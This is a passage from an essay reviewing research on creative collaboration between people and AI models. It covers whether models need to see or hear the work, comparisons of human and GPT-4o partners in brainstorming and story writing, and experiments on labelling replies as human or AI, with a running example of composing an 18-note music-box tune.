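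Codex gained more from looking carefully at the original video. By default, it shrank the frames and tiled them into one image, which hid detail. When Zhang and colleagues told it to inspect the frames one by one at full size, its movement scores rose by 11.6 to 15.6 per cent and its appearance scores by 7.3 to 22.0 per cent. They wrote this instruction after watching Codex fail on the same test, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. But the finding suggests that a maker with a particular sound in mind should send the chatbot an example of it, as well as recordings of the drafts.

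Two other experiments found gains of similar size. In *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026), a small model built interactive web pages. Without feedback from the displayed page, its score for visual accuracy fell from 58.05 to 54.34, while its score for how the page responded to users barely changed. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), an agent that wrote programs with windows and buttons completed 24.79 per cent of its tasks with text feedback alone. It completed 27.64 per cent when it could see the screen while looking for bugs, and 28.29 per cent when it also had a screenshot while fixing them. Sight helped more with finding bugs than with fixing them, which is encouraging for the third set-up, where a model can see the work but not change it.

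Agents have meanwhile become much better at finishing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, against about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index compares whole agents, so it can't show how much of the rise came from better perception. The experiments suggest that seeing the output accounts for a modest part, since sight alone improved results by only a few points.

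### Music without listening

*Libretto* (Xu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent revises music that nobody, including the agent, has heard. The agent, Claude Code, writes the piece as text, giving each note a pitch, a starting point in the bar and a length. A program then measures 29 features, such as note density and repetition between bars, and compares them with 314 existing songs. If a feature is extreme, the system gives the agent feedback in a musician's terms, for example that the texture is too sparse. The agent gets up to three rounds, and the system keeps the best version.

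The pass rate rose from 12 to 39 per cent for filling a gap in an existing piece, and from 62 to 94 per cent (ten to 15 out of 16) for whole pieces. The feedback comes from a measuring program and involves no perception, so a partner can revise usefully without hearing the work. How usefully is less clear, because the system's pass mark depends on the same measurements that the feedback describes, and no listeners rated the results. Xu also compared several rounds with a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from having more tries, an explanation that Sharma and colleagues ruled out in their test. The notation's acknowledged omissions include loudness, small deviations in timing, the original instruments' tone and unpitched drums.

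Models can be given recordings, but they don't yet listen very well. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) gave models the same pieces as a recording, an image of the score and ABC notation, and asked the same multiple-choice questions each time. A typical question asks for the fourth note of the soprano part or the number of Fs in the alto. On a set of 20 choral pieces, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight systems tested, got 75 per cent right from ABC, 35 per cent from the image and 31 per cent from the recording, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

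The comparison is slightly unfair to listening, because the researchers note that it may be impossible to pick out one labelled voice in a mixed recording, and few human listeners could count the Fs in an alto part by ear. Newer models have also appeared since Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in February 2026. But *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well* (2026) likewise reports that large models that accept audio do far worse than small specialised ones on many simple music tasks, so its researchers gave their co-writing agent a dedicated listening component.

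A maker who wants to check whether a tune uses a note that the comb doesn't have is better off sending the chatbot the note names, even if they have a good recording. A recording is still worth sending for what the notes leave out, though the chatbot may miss the squeak in it. Being unable to see or hear the work made little difference to models in these experiments, perhaps partly because they still read text better than they interpret images and sound. If their perception improves, the gap between models with and without access to the work could grow.

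### Proofs, proteins and music boxes

How much a partner loses by not perceiving the work depends on where the work's faults show up. Wang and colleagues sort artefacts by how people or programs have to observe them. Text has to be read, pictures displayed, audio and video played, and software used.

A mathematical proof is at one extreme because it consists entirely of symbols, and a proof-checking program can test every step of a proof written in its language. A text-only model with such a program has everything it needs to find out whether the proof is valid. But the checker won't catch a proof of something slightly different from what the mathematician meant, or one that teaches nobody anything.

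A protein design is also a string of letters, but only a laboratory test can show whether the protein sticks to its target. A human biologist can't tell by looking at the design either. A model that gets the test results is in much the same position as a colleague who reads them in an email, so perception gives the human partner little advantage here.

A language model gets every word of a poem, as it does with a proof, but it may still miss the poem's sound and its look on the page. In *Language as a Material Interface for Creative LLM Interaction*, McCormack, McNamara and colleagues (2026) argue that language models treat text only as tokens and miss this material side. They lent four writers and artists a device for composing with a language model by arranging word tiles, and interviewed them after two weeks. One of them, a poet called Ed, always reads his poems aloud to hear the rhythm: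 "if you trip over a word, you know it's wrong." A model can learn a lot about metre and rhyme from text, and the research that Holyoak describes found one planning its rhymes ahead. But Ed finds some of his faults by stumbling over words as he speaks them, which a model that only processes text cannot do.

A music box tune lies between a proof and a protein. Note names settle some questions about it, and only the finished box settles others:

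| What the note names can show | What somebody has to hear |
|---|---|
| Whether every note is on the 18-tooth comb | Whether every tooth sounds clean |
| Whether the tune fits into 17 seconds at a steady speed | How it sounds as the spring runs down and the cylinder slows |
| How often a note repeats, and how soon | Whether those repeats make this mechanism drag or squeak |
| How many notes sound together | Whether the low note drowns the melody in this wooden case |
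| Whether the last note is the home note | Whether the ending leads nicely back into the opening as the cylinder turns |

A program can do everything in the left-hand column, and a chatbot can do most of it, though it may miscount. The maker can get a fair idea of the last row on the right without the box, by playing the tune in a loop on the keyboard. An agent could also play the notes through a simulated music box and examine the audio. But the simulation would squeak only if its programmer had worked out when real combs squeak, and sellers don't specify in their advice how many repeats are too many, so the maker would learn more from a single prototype than from any amount of simulation.

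### Makers who cannot see or hear

People also make things, and know things, without perceiving them. Three cases resemble the model's position, each up to a point.

People born blind can know a lot about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and the texture of skin or fur. They disagreed most about colour, which sighted people find the easiest of these to put into words, so the blind participants can't have been relying mainly on remembered descriptions. They seem to have inferred much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

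This supports the idea that a text-only model could know a lot about how things look, by inference as well as by repetition. But blind people also learn by touch, such as by stroking dogs and setting cups down on tables, while Sharma's models made mistakes about textures and how objects rest on one another. A model has also processed far more descriptions by sighted people than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so it can probably recite the colours of animals better than Kim's blind participants. Models and blind people are therefore likely to make different mistakes, and we can't use one to predict the other.

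Beethoven is the usual example of a composer who couldn't hear his work. He could hear very little when he finished the Ninth Symphony, but he had heard well until his late twenties and could imagine an orchestra from a page of notes. He is therefore a fair comparison for a multimodal model working blindfolded, as GPT-6 Astra did, but a bad one for a text-only model, which has no earlier hearing to draw on. Christine Sun Kim, an artist who has been deaf from birth and makes much of her work about sound, is a closer comparison. But she feels vibrations, and she knows from her own life how hearing people behave around noise, which is part of her subject. Both artists had more access to sound than a chatbot working from a list of note names.

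Sol LeWitt's wall drawings most closely resemble the second set-up. From 1968 he wrote instructions for drawings, often only a few lines about which marks to make and where, and other people carried them out. They have continued to do so since his death in 2007. He didn't need to see a wall drawing for it to be his. A chatbot that writes a prompt for an image generator also supplies the words, and the generator makes the image.

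LeWitt, though, had seen many lines on walls. He had drawn some of the works himself, and he could visit the others and change how he wrote the next set of instructions. He also chose this way of working and accepted that different hands would produce different drawings, so a variation he hadn't foreseen was not a mistake. But a squeak in the fourth bar of the niece's tune is a fault. The people who carry out LeWitt's instructions can also use their judgment or ask somebody when a wall has a door in it, while an image generator usually fills in whatever the prompt leaves out without asking. A chatbot never hears the box, but the maker can wind it up, listen, and type that the fourth bar squeaks.

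## Whether people create better with a human partner than with a model

The maker might have written a better tune with a friend's help than with a chatbot's. Psychologists have begun to compare human and AI partners, mostly on short verbal tasks. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Clin Lai, Simone Luchini, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Roger Beaty randomly assigned people to 68 pairs of two humans or to 72 pairs of one human and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They preregistered the study, publishing their plans before collecting data.

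Each pair wrote short stories together and did the alternate uses task, a standard brainstorming test in which people list unusual uses for an object such as a brick. Partners took turns, and the researchers varied who went first.

Pairs working with GPT-4o listed about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for human pairs. The model's ideas were about 13 words long and people's about three, and the GPT-4o pairs' advantage in originality disappeared when the researchers accounted for length, as Beaty explained to McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another in meaning, and this difference grew as they went on.

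The researchers then looked only at the ideas each person had contributed, not their partner's. People working with GPT-4o came up with less varied ideas of their own than people working with another person, so the model's weak suggestions were not the only problem. Lai suggests that they may have been less engaged. Beaty adds that people draw on their own odd experiences, whereas a model is trained to be fairly predictable.

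### Length and originality

*Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar experiment, in which Min Tang and colleagues assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another student, with Google, or with ChatGPT under one of two sets of instructions. Human judges rated the human pairs' ideas the most original on all three brainstorming tasks, and the pairs' lead was largest on the task about a fork. ChatGPT users did no better than Google users. On a fourth task, which asked for a useful solution to a problem, the groups did not differ significantly.

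In contrast, an automated scoring system rated the ideas from the ChatGPT groups higher. Tang's team found that the system favored longer text, and the ChatGPT groups' advantage disappeared when the team corrected for length. Researchers who rely on automatic scores can therefore mistake a model's wordiness for creativity.

The comparison was also uneven because a human pair had two people thinking about the fork, while a student using Google or ChatGPT was thinking alone. Tang's results could mean that people are better partners than models or, more simply, that two people think of more than one does.

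In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) limited the length of GPT-4's replies by telling it to offer one idea per turn, in a single sentence. Their software also rejected any reply that shared more than half its words with an earlier message. Each of 62 students did three four-minute sessions, one with another student, one with GPT-4 and one in which they only read a list of 16 ideas. Crowdworkers rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. Sessions with GPT-4 scored 0.11 points lower than sessions with a person. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point.

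The average concealed differences between people. Students with a strong drive to pursue goals scored about 0.25 points higher with GPT-4 than with the list. Less driven students scored 0.35 points lower with a human partner than with the list. In human pairs, people who said they had left the thinking to their partner came up with ideas that were less original, but this pattern did not appear with GPT-4. These findings are exploratory, and the last one rests on only 20 people, but it suggests that a human partner can also make someone lazy.

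### Learning to use a model

In most of these experiments, people had a few minutes with a new partner. The maker has several evenings and might get better at working with the chatbot. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports three studies of this by Luna Luan, Yeun Joon Kim and Jing Zhou.

In one study, 162 people worked either with or without a generative AI system on problems such as how society could save water. The pairs that included AI did not become more creative over ten rounds. A second study, with 166 people, found that neither proposing ideas for the AI to respond to nor asking it for ideas made such pairs more creative over time. Co-development, in which the person and the AI criticised an idea and refined it together, did help, but people did not do more of it as the rounds went by. In a third study, also with 166 people,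 the researchers told participants to do more co-development, and creativity then rose from round to round.

Someone who tells the chatbot that an ending is weak and works on it with the chatbot is doing co-development, unlike someone who just types "another one". The three studies are good evidence for choosing co-development, but they didn't compare the AI with a human partner, so they don't show that a friend would have been worse. Two people working together might also benefit from being told to refine their ideas.

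The order of work may matter as well. In the randomised trial *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*, 112 students wrote a story in two stages, working either after the AI, before it, alongside it, or without it. Ten trained raters and a scoring model judged the stories. Students who took turns with the AI, in either order, wrote less creative stories than students who worked alone, and those who worked alongside it did no better than those who worked alone. With about 28 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

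A larger experiment found a benefit from using ChatGPT. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people in a Venice laboratory to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things by thought alone. Some had ChatGPT in the same window to use as they liked. Four evaluators, who did not know who had used it, scored each text from 1 to 10. Access to ChatGPT raised scores, but only for people who used it. Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. This doesn't show that sending more queries improved the texts, because people chose how many to send, and those who sent eight may have differed from those who sent two.

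Asking ChatGPT for ideas helped mainly because people who did so then used more of its wording in their texts. Someone like Chiang, who objects to letting AI do the writing, could fairly say that the evaluators were partly scoring ChatGPT's writing.

The quality of the model matters too. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026), people who wrote with a weaker model did no better than the model alone, and they imitated its complicated style without writing better. The paper calls this a "collaboration trap". The maker would be in a similar position if they followed a poor chatbot's suggestion to fill 17 seconds with arpeggios.

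### Stories that pass from hand to hand

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 879 people and GPT-4o filled places in grids of 25. Some grids had only people, some only GPT-4o, and some both. Every grid started with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, the person or model in each place chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it.

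A separate group of 100 people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. Stories from the AI-only grids averaged 3.57, compared with 2.48 for the human-only grids and 2.33 for the mixed ones. Ratings rose over time for the mixed and AI-only stories but not for the human-only ones.

The researchers also measured how much the stories in a grid differed from one another. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but grew more alike, and by the end the stories in the mixed grids were more varied. GPT-4o soon dropped John and his key and drifted towards words such as "celestial" and "dreams", while people kept John, the key and the cat. The instructions asked everyone to elaborate on the story, so people were arguably following them more faithfully, even though raters found their stories less creative.

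Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, gave people and models separate jobs. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. With 333 people and 427 stories, they found that all-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains.

One person then took over one step in an otherwise all-AI chain. When a person wrote the plan, the stories were more varied than the AI's own and just as creative. When a person did the revising, the stories were also more varied, but less creative. Having a person write or review the draft made much less difference to variety.

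Li's human stories were more varied than the AI's, while Shiiku's human stories were less varied than the AI's. The most likely explanation is that everyone in Shiiku's grids started with John and his cat and kept what they were given, while Li's planners started with a writing prompt and had to invent the story themselves. The two teams also measured variety differently.

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) reports a similar division in 87 stories that a person and a language model took turns writing. The human turns introduced more new material and had more influence on what came next. This favours a partnership in which the maker decides what kind of tune the niece should have and lets the chatbot work out some of the notes. But all of this evidence comes from prose, and a tune for 18 teeth leaves the maker less room to plan.

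### When the model does better

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 human pairs with GPT-4. Each pair chatted online and wrote solutions of 50 to 100 words to three problems: poor food in a staff cafeteria, disruptive employee parties and wasted water. GPT-4 solved the same problems both alone and as two copies that passed a solution back and forth. Trained judges rated the solutions for creativity, novelty and usefulness.

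Pairs of GPT-4 agents beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. A single GPT-4, which had only one try, beat the human pairs in two tasks and matched them in the third. The humans and the models had the same target length, so longer answers are less likely to explain these results than those in Tang's experiment.

The agents had a procedural advantage because they kept revising until one of them gave the solution 10 out of 10, which took about four exchanges. The human pairs had no similar requirement. The experiment also had no condition in which a person worked with the model, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would be a better partner than a friend, although two copies of GPT-4 may be better than two strangers at inventing uses for cafeteria leftovers.

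Older research mostly asked whether people do better with AI than without it. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, many of them on making decisions. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did relatively better on tasks that involved creating something. Writers can therefore cite the study for or against working with AI, depending on which comparison they choose. Someone who writes a better tune with a chatbot than alone might have got a better one still by letting the chatbot write all of it.

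The best case for mixing people and machines comes from *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), in which groups of people and AI agents searched for answers by making guesses. Mixed groups performed best while keeping their guesses varied. Groups of different AI systems reproduced some of this benefit, which suggests that part of it came from having partners who differ, whether or not they are human.

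### What comparing pairs cannot show

Even if Lai's human pairs had more varied ideas because of their partners, the partners' feelings and life experience may not be the reason. GPT-4o also differed from a human partner in several other ways, any of which might explain the result.

Sharing a partner may explain why the ideas people developed with GPT-4o were less varied. Each person in a human pair had a partner nobody else had, while 72 people shared GPT-4o. If twenty musicians all consulted the same friend, their tunes would probably be rather similar, however much the friend felt. Beaty mentions that the sameness appeared when the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, which is where a shared partner would have this effect.

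A model also replies at once, in full sentences, and always has something to add, whereas a person's hesitation gives their partner time to think of something. When Hemmatian's team imposed strict turns and short replies, the difference in originality disappeared, but they did not report on variety.

Habit alone could also produce the disengagement that Lai suspects. Most people have learned to expect a stranger to contribute and to feel embarrassed if they contribute nothing themselves, but many have learned to ask a chatbot and wait for the answer.

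Human and model partners differed less in memory in these experiments than they do in a maker's own work. The sessions were short, the chat window kept everything the partners typed, and the human partners were strangers with no shared past. A friend of twenty years might do much better than a stranger, or might keep laughing at the same jokes and writing the same endings. None of the experiments compared such a friend with a model that had months of notes.

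Perceiving the work hardly matters in the pair studies, because a list of uses for a fork is text and both partners get all of it. That makes the studies a cleaner test than building a music box would be, but they don't measure how a partner's inability to hear a squeak would affect the collaboration.

The pair studies also don't test current models. They used GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024, and the successors to both are much stronger. A newer model might offer more original ideas, or follow an instruction to vary them, but everybody who used it would still have the same partner.

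### The same words with different labels

Researchers can change what people believe about who wrote a reply, though they can't give a model feelings and keep everything else the same. If identical replies have different effects when people think a human wrote them, the difference must come from that belief.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 students in Germany. The students answered a series of questions, some quite personal, and after each answer read a reply from a supposed partner. The replies had been prepared in advance, half by real students and half by PaLM 2, an older Google model that had invented six student characters. Afterwards, the students chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

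When people believed their partner was human, the model's replies to the personal questions made them feel closer than the real students' replies did, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85. The model's characters disclosed more about themselves, all of it fictional. In a second study, the researchers told some people they were talking to an AI, whether the replies came from the model or a person. The AI label reduced closeness slightly, accounting for about 1.5 per cent of the variation. People still felt closer to the supposed AI after the conversation than before it, but they wrote shorter answers to it.

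If the maker gives a chatbot shorter answers because it is a chatbot, the chatbot has less to work with, and its next suggestion may be worse.

Experiments on feeling understood have found much the same. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes one in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, unless they believed an AI had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another in which all the replies came from an AI but were randomly labelled. People found the replies labelled "human" more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected an AI had edited them. The paper's own finding is that people choose human empathy even though they rate AI empathy higher.

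Labelling a text as AI-written can lower people's opinion of the writer's competence as well as its empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice that the researchers attributed to a human, an AI or both. People rated the "human" advice as more empathetic and more reliable than the "AI" advice, and equally easy to understand. The standardised differences were small, at 0.27 for empathy and 0.28 for reliability.

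Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) found in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* that people's reactions depended on how good and how human-like the replies seemed, rather than on a label.

The evidence on creative work is more mixed. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 readers rated short stories that were labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by an AI, or unlabeled. The average ratings were 4.72 for "human", 4.52 for "AI" and 4.37 for no label, and the differences were not significant. But with roughly 85 readers per label, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on medical advice.

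*The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and AI models to judge how well passages captured a literary style. Both favoured passages with a human's name on them. Without labels, the models showed almost no preference, choosing the AI's version 49.4 per cent of the time. The bias persisted with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the passages were credited to "an award-winning AI". If models feel nothing, as sceptics claim, their bias can't come from missing a connection with another being that feels. They presumably learned it from what people write about AI, and people may have learned some of their own bias in the same way.

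PsyPost reports studies in which people who read creative work labelled as AI-made became more confident in their own creativity than people who read the same work labelled as human-made. The label made no difference with factual writing. The researchers think people see AI as a weaker rival in creative work, so comparing themselves with it is flattering. Creating with AI seems to have a different effect. In Tang's experiment, only the human pairs gained confidence, and people who had used ChatGPT tended to credit it with most of the creative work.

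However, reading a work is different from making one with a partner, and very few labelling experiments test the second. In a small one that does, 30 people took turns drawing pictures with a partner over the web. The researchers introduced the partner as either a human or an AI, but it was always a person working for them. Participants rated the "human" as more creative, although it behaved in the same way, and they worked with the two differently. Thirty people is too few to settle anything, but this kind of evidence bears most directly on the person making the work.

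Even a perfect labelling experiment would not isolate the effect of believing that a partner feels something. When people learn that their partner is an AI, they also learn that it doesn't get tired, has processed an enormous amount of text, won't gossip about their bad ideas and may be bland. The medical results suggest that some of these beliefs matter as much as the belief about feeling.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

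A better experiment could borrow parts from several of these. Suppose that each participant writes a tune for an 18-note music box over three evenings. They have a keyboard to try things out on and a partner they can reach only through a text chat. The researchers would vary these things separately:

1. **The partner.** It is either a trained musician or a model. Both send one suggestion per turn, of no more than two sentences, after the same delay.
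2. **The label.** Participants hear that the partner is a human or that it is an AI, whichever it is. Kleinert's team crossed source and label like this.
3. **What people hear about feeling.** Everyone in this part works with a model and knows it. Some read that philosophers take seriously the possibility that such systems have experiences, and others read the case that they have none. Both texts can be honest, because the question is open.
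4. **Variety.** In some groups one musician or one model works with twenty makers, and in others each maker gets a different musician or a different model.
5. **Memory.** On the second and third evenings, the partner either has notes on what the two decided earlier or starts afresh.

Nobody could test all the combinations at once, so researchers would need to run a series of experiments. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a label effect as small as 0.27, they would need about 215 people per label, or 430 in all, roughly twice as many as Lai's team had.

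At the end, a workshop would make the boxes, and listeners who didn't know how the tunes were written would rate them. Researchers would also measure how much the tunes differed, how much each maker wrote to the partner, and which bars were the maker's own. A week later, everyone would write another tune alone, to test whether the partner had taught them anything or just done the work for them.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) told people only after the task whether their partner had been human or AI, so its researchers could separate the effect of the partner's identity from the effect of what people believed it to be. They suggest that people who mistake an AI for a human may do worse because they spend effort on courtesies that help only with humans. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) hid AI teammates behind neutral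 names while groups invented a film plot, then asked everyone who they thought was human. Asking the same question in the music-box experiment would show whether participants had believed the label.

If makers did equally well with the musician and the model once the researchers had matched everything else, a partner's feelings would make no difference to the tunes in this task. If the musician did better, we still couldn't conclude that feeling was the reason, because the musician might know more about music boxes. If makers did worse after reading that the model feels nothing, their beliefs about feeling would affect their work, whether or not those beliefs were true.

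### What writers and designers say they miss

Interviews can show what people notice, though they can't establish cause and effect. The design teams in *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025) worked together to prompt ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Most of them regarded the AI as a tool. They said it couldn't join in the team's discussions, follow emotional nuances or take part in decisions. They left content and tedious jobs to it and directed the work themselves, although they also hoped it would surprise them.

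Only the complaint about emotional nuance is obviously connected to feeling. A system could join a discussion without feeling anything, and some current ones can follow a conversation between several people and interrupt it. But the designers also preferred their teammates' ideas to the AI's, and they asked each other, rather than the AI, for comments on what it produced. They may have been loyal to their colleagues or thought that a colleague's opinion was a better guide to how other people would see the design.

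Some people feel less connected to creative work when they use AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) asked 201 Americans who used AI at least twice a week to recall, in random order, one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They felt less authentic about the AI-assisted work and less attached to it. People choose what to use AI for, so they may have cared less about those projects from the start. But *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) also reports that generative AI improved people's creative writing while making the experience of writing poorer.

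These complaints would remain even if the chatbot had feelings, since a maker would also have less to be proud of if a friend wrote most of the tune. *The Kate Chopin experiment* (2026) compared interviews with ten writers, who all wrote a particular story, to an analysis of four models producing the same story, and found fundamental differences in how they worked. The writers did their own research and writing. A maker who wants the tune to feel like their own can do the same for the parts they care about most, and play the chatbot's endings to a friend before choosing one.
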